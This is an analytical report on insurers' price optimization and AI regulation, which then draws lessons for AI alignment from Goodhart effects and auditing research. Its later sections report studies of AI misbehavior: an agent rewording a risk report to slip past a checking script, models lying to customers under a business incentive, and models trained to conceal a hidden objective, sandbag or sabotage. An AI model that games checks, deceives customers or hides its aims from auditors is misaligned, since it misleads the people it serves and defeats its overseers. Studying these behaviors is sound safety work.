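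The ban limits what an insurer can charge a renewing customer relative to a new one, but the insurer can still estimate who is likely to stay and charge those people more from the first day. Chan and colleagues found that margins still rose with how long customers had stayed, though much less than before. One accepted explanation is that insurers set different margins for different types of customer, which "is not in breach of the rules", and that the types with high margins tend to stay longer.

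In the earlier example from Allstate, the most profitable price was $1,300 for the loyal customer and $1,050 for the shopper. A British insurer could quote each of them that same price at first purchase and at renewal, and its system would still be using predicted loyalty to maximize profit.

Competition makes this harder because new customers are looking at prices. An insurer can avoid this problem by selling more than one product. Suppose a policy costs £400 to provide. The insurer has 900 existing customers who will renew at £600, and it could attract 300 new ones for at most £450.

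| Pricing | Existing customers pay | New customers pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | £600 | £450 | £195,000 |
| One product, low price | £450 | £450 | £60,000 |
| One product, high price | £600 | None buy | £180,000 |
| Two products | £600 | £450 | £195,000 |

In the last row, the insurer keeps the old product at £600 and launches a near copy at £450. A new customer who asked for the old product would also be quoted £600, so the insurer treats new and renewing customers of each product alike. Every customer pays what they would have paid without the ban.

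The FCA recognizes this risk and describes two examples in its evaluation. In "brand cycling", a firm attracts customers to a cheap brand, raises the price for everyone once the brand is large, and starts again with another. In tiered pricing, a firm renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and adds a cheaper "Bronze" version to attract new customers. The FCA judges case by case whether such a strategy is avoidance, and it doesn't estimate how common avoidance is. Most of the breaches its supervisors found were technical errors.

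Coen and colleagues looked for these responses in 8 million enquiries to Compare the Market, the largest UK price comparison site for car insurance, from 2019 to 2023. They used purchases one and two years earlier to estimate how many existing customers of each type a product had. After the ban, moving from the smallest to nearly the largest share of existing customers cut a product's chance of being the cheapest quote by nine percentage points. The average chance was only 0.7%, so this is a very large effect. It appeared just as the ban took effect and was also present among products from the same firm. Insurers were keeping prices high on products with many existing customers and using other products to compete.

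The third of firms with the most existing customers also increased their number of products by 50%, while other firms' ranges hardly changed. A general trend towards cheaper policies doesn't easily explain this difference, because it would have affected firms of every size.

Customers who didn't switch were still paying 40% more than the cheapest price available to them. The cheapest policy may offer less cover or come from an insurer with lower costs, so the figure doesn't measure overcharging. It does show that customers can still save money by shopping around, which the ban was meant to make less necessary.

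### Did profit move to extras or finance?

An insurer that loses margin on the policy might recover it by charging more for breakdown cover or monthly payments, or by covering less. The FCA anticipated part of this by applying the ban to related products. Chan and colleagues found little change in which features the firms in their sample included in the main policy and which they sold as extras. Claims payouts were also stable until 2023, but many later claims were still unsettled. The compulsory excess on car policies (the part of a claim that the customer must pay) rose.

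Fairer Finance, a consumer research group, argues that the ban helped push up prices and accelerated the "hollowing out" of cover. It points out that many car policies no longer cover windscreens. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on the comparison site Go.Compare almost tripled after the ban began. A quarter of the firms in the FCA's sample didn't sell such policies, so the FCA's data may understate the change. Household budgets were tight in those years, which would have raised demand for basic cover even without the ban.

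Insurers could have shifted profit into finance, since 48% of home and car policyholders paid in installments in 2023. The average financing cost recorded on car policies rose 13%, from £24.53 before the ban to £27.66 after it, while the total price rose 12%. The average financing cost on home policies fell from £6.15 to £4.86. These averages give little sign that insurers shifted profit into finance, but the evaluation doesn't measure the profit on finance or extras separately.

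The FCA's *Premium Finance Market Study* (2026) reports that average annual installment rates in its sample fell from 23.3% in 2022 to 19.2% in 2026. The FCA rejected a ban on charging interest, partly because insurers would probably raise premiums to recover the revenue.

### Forbidding a purpose

A rule could forbid the objective itself, as Maryland's 2014 bulletin and similar bans in other states do for price optimization. The insurer in the British example would break such a rule if it had priced the two products according to how likely customers were to stay, regardless of the prices it set.

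Violations are hard to prove because the regulator has to find out what the insurer optimized. New Mexico approved Allstate's plan without knowing whether it contained a retention model. An insurer could also hide a loyalty markup in its cost estimates.

The FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023, is a broader rule of this type. It requires firms to show that a price is reasonable for the benefits the customer gets. In the premium finance study, the regulator used the duty to challenge firms with high rates, and three of them cut their average rate from 37.6% to 30.5%. The duty can cover practices that no specific rule mentions, but it depends on the regulator's judgment and willingness to examine firms one at a time.

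The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an insurer to write down its objective. It classes as high-risk AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The technical file for each system must describe what it is designed to optimize for. Developers must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Insurers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

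The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

The file is for authorities, not customers. The insurance entry leaves out car and home cover, where most of the evidence on price optimization comes from. It also doesn't mention claims, so a tool that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home would probably fall outside it. Even for a health premium, an insurer could truthfully record in the file that its model predicts medical costs, then leave staff to add a loyalty markup later in a spreadsheet.

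### Requiring a person to deny care

Several states have responded to cases like *Lokken* by regulating who makes the decision. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health insurers to have a physician or another qualified professional, not AI, make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool they use must also consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on group data. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

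These laws would stop an insurer from sending out denials without anyone reviewing the file. They do less about a target that affects denials by changing what staff do. As in the earlier example of nursing home reviews, wrongful denials can rise when coordinators refer more patients, even if physicians make every denial. The California rule on group data is more useful because an insurer could not decide a case "solely" on an estimate drawn from similar patients. But the insurer could comply by adding the patient's chart and still give the estimate most of the weight.

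These state laws generally don't protect the patients in the best-known lawsuits, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. In September 2026, Connecticut announced AI rules for two plans it runs itself, its state employee plan and a related plan. *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026) reports that the plans serve more than 270,000 members.

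### Requiring procedures

Most American regulation of insurers' AI deals with how companies supervise it. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin reminding insurers that existing laws on unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program covering governance, testing and outside vendors, and produce records when a regulator asks. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, DC had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

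The bulletin is guidance, not a model law. An insurer using a retention model could follow the bulletin fully by listing the model in its inventory, naming an executive responsible for it, checking that it predicts renewals accurately and filing the results. These steps don't require anyone to ask whether renewal probability should affect the price, although good records would help a regulator who did ask.

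The NAIC has since built a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners check these programs. Drafts cover how widely a company uses AI, how it governs its systems, and what data its high-risk models use. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, describes the argument over the tool at the NAIC's fall meeting in December 2025.

Trade groups for life, health, property and other insurers called the pilot one-sided because regulators could choose whether to take part and companies could not. They objected that it had no set end date and might begin before the tool was final. They also feared that regulators would penalize companies for what a trial version revealed, and asked regulators to use the answers only to improve the tool.

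The last request has some merit, because a company that expects punishment will answer a new questionnaire as narrowly as it can, and regulators will learn less about whether the questions work. But volunteers would probably be the insurers with the best records, so a voluntary pilot would show little about how the tool performs on the rest.

At the meeting, the regulators committed to a pilot in 2026, with ten companies expected to take part and further drafts to follow. The pilot began early that year in 12 states. In September 2026 the NAIC moved to extend it to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The extension matters for pricing and claims because many of the models that affect customers there are older and simpler than the chatbots that dominate public debate.

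The states' authority is in dispute. During the week of the 2025 meeting, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national framework for AI. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, said the states' work was consistent with federal law.

California's Department of Insurance is still gathering information to decide whether it needs new safeguards. In November 2026 it sent insurers a survey about their AI systems, oversight and vendors, with answers due on December 30 (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). It has also scheduled a public workshop for December 15.

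Connecticut has moved further toward testing with a proposal, published by December 4, that would require insurers to keep testing their systems after launch and to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Repeated tests can catch a model that becomes less accurate or starts to treat groups differently as its data change. Their value depends on what the insurer compares the model's predictions with. For example, if an insurer compares the predicted lengths of nursing home stays with the actual lengths, but ended many of those stays itself, the model will look more accurate the more closely staff follow it.

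## Do the lessons from insurance carry over to other AI systems?

An argument from insurance to AI in general needs three premises:

1. AI systems in use today optimize proxies for what people want.
2. The gap between proxy and goal can harm people while the system's measured performance looks good.
3. Similar gaps will arise in more capable AI.

The first premise is true but doesn't establish much, because proxies are unavoidable. It doesn't show how often the proxy is a bad one, and the insurance cases can't show that either. Reporters, regulators and plaintiffs investigated those cases because something seemed wrong, so the cases aren't a fair sample of insurers' models.

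The care-management algorithm is good evidence for the second premise because it predicted costs well but passed over sicker Black patients. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen. Several other cases are weaker evidence because the harm is either projected, as with Allstate's Maryland plan, or alleged, as in *Lokken*.

The argument is most likely to fail at its third premise, which is a prediction about systems very unlike a pricing model. Some kinds of proxy failure should get worse as optimization gets stronger, but others may not.

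### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, because picking the highest scores also favors positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. An insurer does something similar when it compares many prices and takes the one with the highest estimated revenue. Suppose 20 prices would each bring in $100 per customer, and the estimates are typically off by $5 in either direction. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about $109, so the insurer will usually earn less than it estimated. The insurance example closely fits regressional Goodhart, but it illustrates a known statistical hazard and is not a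 finding about a particular company.

The care-management algorithm only partly fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart effects. They describe a variant in which something affects the measure but not the goal. Access to care affected spending in this way, but access varied by race, so the error was systematic rather than random. They also define a Goodhart effect as optimization breaking a relationship between measure and goal, but spending was already a poor guide to Black patients' needs before anyone ranked patients by it.

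In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an insurer might fit a retention model to renewals with premium increases under 5%, then use it to choose increases of 20%. None of the insurance cases described so far clearly fits.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the measure changes what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters test scores, which teaches the students nothing. nH Predict may have a feedback loop of this kind, in which stays that insurers cut short lower the estimates for later patients, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

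Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Medicare Advantage is the closest insurance example of any of the four types of Goodhart effect, because private plans search old charts for diagnoses that raise their payments.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, points out that the category is very broad. It covers both a plan that finds an accurate diagnosis and a plan that submits a false one, although a regulator would treat them very differently.

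Allstate's pricing doesn't fit any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories, because they measure failure against the goal that the optimizer intends. Allstate intended to keep customers, and its retention models estimated how likely customers were to stay. Its proposed prices departed instead from the goal that customers and regulators had in mind.

### Do more capable systems make the gap worse?

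Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as optimization gets stronger, which makes them especially important for AI. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Options that score 2 points above average then have true values 1 point above average, on average, and those that score 4 points above have true values 2 points above. The score overstates how good these options are, but a higher score still predicts a better option.

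The result can reverse if huge errors are much more common than huge true values. The top scores then come mostly from errors, and among those scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Knowing that a system uses a proxy isn't enough to tell which situation applies.

Capable systems can also manipulate the proxy themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. Its results don't cover this kind of manipulation, called adversarial Goodhart, because its language models weren't powerful enough for it. The paper warned that its findings might not hold for models that were.

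There are now some signs of this. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) whose job included detecting risks. It discovered that a checking script rejected reports containing terms such as "penalties" and "high risk", and it reworded its report to avoid them instead of flagging the conflict. The agent had the same role as the private plans in Medicare.

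Ordinary business instructions can have a milder effect. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) gave eight language models ambiguous safety documents from a fictional manufacturer, such as a report of rising workplace accidents with a reassuring comment from a manager. Across 3,600 trials, adding an instruction to maximize profitability raised the share of responses that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

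In a follow-up experiment, an instruction to prioritize safety had almost no effect, so the effect seems to depend on which objective the model is given. But telling models to use sound business judgment raised dismissals by 7.2 points, close to the 8.3-point increase under the profit instruction, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to profit. Three of the eight models hardly changed. The documents were also deliberately ambiguous, so accepting the reassurance wasn't necessarily a mistake.

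*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closer to claims handling. It put 18 models in the role of customer-service agents in eight fields, including health insurance claims. Each model first answered a neutral question about whether the customer was owed something. If it answered correctly, it then spoke to a simulated customer, with a private business incentive to deny the claim but no instruction to lie.

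On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations. GPT-5.5 never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in more than half. Explicit instructions to deceive raised the average to about 69%. These averages cover all eight fields, so they are not error rates for insurance alone.

This evidence supports a weaker version of the third premise. Similar gaps can arise in more capable AI, but the large differences between models suggest that the gaps aren't inevitable.

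### Did anything go wrong with the technology?

A skeptic could accept all this and still doubt that insurance has much to do with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A pricing model doesn't plan, and it doesn't resist when an actuary retrains it to predict a different label. When the care-management algorithm's maker tested a better label, most of the racial disparity disappeared. Researchers who worry about advanced AI are concerned that a system might keep its old objective after retraining, or hide it. The insurance cases include no example of this, so they provide no evidence about how likely it is.

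The skeptic can add that people chose all of these targets. Allstate's staff knew about the retention models, even if its customers didn't. But a language model's developers may not know what objective their training produced, so requiring them to disclose it may reveal nothing. The care-management case falls in between. The manufacturer knew it was predicting cost, but it confirmed the racial disparity only after outside researchers contacted it.

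The most damaging objection is that the company may have got what it wanted. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) models an insurer as a firm that maximizes profit within legal and capital limits. On this view, charging loyal customers more is the correct choice for the insurer wherever the law allows it. If customers lose out, the fault lies with the limits or with what the insurer told customers, and a more accurate model would only find the markup more reliably.

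One way to tell a technical failure from a conflict of interests is to ask whether the company would close the gap if the fix cost nothing to build. The manufacturer of the care-management tool probably would, since it helped test a new label, so that case looks mainly technical. Allstate's Maryland plan looks like a conflict of interests, because pricing on cost alone would have meant losing the customers the company hoped to keep.

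Medicare's payment formula has a technical flaw in its reliance on diagnosis codes. The plans that gain from this flaw also have a strong incentive to exploit it and oppose corrections.

The nH Predict case could also involve both a technical problem and a conflict of interest. The tool's estimates may understate some patients' needs, and the staff targets point to a conflict because naviHealth's parent company saves money when stays are short. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court has not ruled.

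### Can auditors find an objective that a language model conceals?

Insurance has no example of a system that hides its own objective, but researchers have built some. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to keep this secret. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

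In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models penalize any answer admitting that training had gone wrong, which gave the model an incentive not to admit this.

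In the replication, the model also exploited five flaws that the researchers had left out of this later training, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not only a set of habits. After it was trained not to confess, it almost never revealed the aim, even to automated questioners that had been given the secret. Two indirect questioning methods that had worked on the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples essentially failed on the replicated one.

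Access to training data seems to have helped a great deal. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the AI company Anthropic had AI agents play the same game as the human teams. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Anthropic reports that searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to winning. The training documents described the flaws in plain words, which would explain why searching them helped. Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

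In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues describe a game in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately and auditors tried to identify them. The auditors could not see the training data or compare a model with its original version. The paper reports that questioning the models from outside was not enough to identify the underperformers. Because the two games involved different behaviors, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access to the training data.

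*AuditBench* is the largest of these tests. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, none of which included the training data. The investigator could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

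The best tool, which had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, raised that to 58.0%. It worked best on models that had learned their behavior from documents, reaching 86.6% on those with the weaker training against confession. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

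An audit's success also depends on how readily a model's behavior reveals what it was trained to do. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical language models and found that auditors who could only question the models did better when the bias showed readily in the answers, with a correlation of 0.79. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

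These experiments are easier than a real investigation in that the researchers planted the objective and could check the answer. Training data would probably also be less useful in a case like *Lokken*, where the court let UnitedHealth withhold the data behind nH Predict, because the laboratory documents described the hidden objective and records of nursing home stays would not.

### How well do language models do insurance work?

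There is little direct evidence from insurance. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as assistants to commercial underwriters. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) had models accept, reject or refer small businesses. *InsClaimBench* (2026) covers car, property and health claims.

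| Test | Sample | Models | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and colleagues | 300 tasks | 13 | 30% to about 90% |
| Richardson and colleagues | 635 applications | 2, in three setups each | 72% to 87% |
| *InsClaimBench* | 3,780 claims | 6 | 74% to 80% |

The errors matter more than the average scores. When asked to recommend products, two of the smaller models that Dsouza and colleagues tested invented insurance products in 58% to 66% of cases. Richardson and colleagues included 127 applications that lacked a decisive fact and should have been referred to a person. GPT-5.2 alone got 56.7% of these right. A setup that split the work into separate checks got 84.3% right, but it could also look up outside information, which GPT-5.2 alone could not.

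*InsClaimBench* shows that a correct decision can hide faulty reasoning. The best model judged 95.5% of individual policy rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. Across the six models, 48% to 67% of all claims had the right payout decision despite at least one wrong judgment along the way. An insurer that checked only the final decision would miss those errors until they changed the outcome of a claim. Human experts got 96.8% of payout decisions right on a sample of about a tenth of the case families.

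All three tests used invented cases. *InsClaimBench* acknowledges that real files can contain missing or conflicting evidence, which would probably make the work harder. Two earlier Chinese benchmarks also found that models struggled with complex reasoning, but their results conflicted on whether specialized models help. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), based on 14,430 questions, found that models built for insurance did better, while *INSEva* (2025) found that financial models did worse than general ones.

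These tests also can't detect a bad target, because they grade models against an answer key. Richardson and colleagues based their key on an underwriting guidebook they generated for the experiment. If the rules in a real insurer's guidebook excluded businesses for a reason unrelated to risk, a model could get a perfect score by rejecting those businesses.

The three do not measure discrimination. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for it in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending five models 40,726 requests in which only the applicant's name changed. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. However, the models nearly always recognized transparent audits as tests. They also favored whichever candidate came first in a list, an effect as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.
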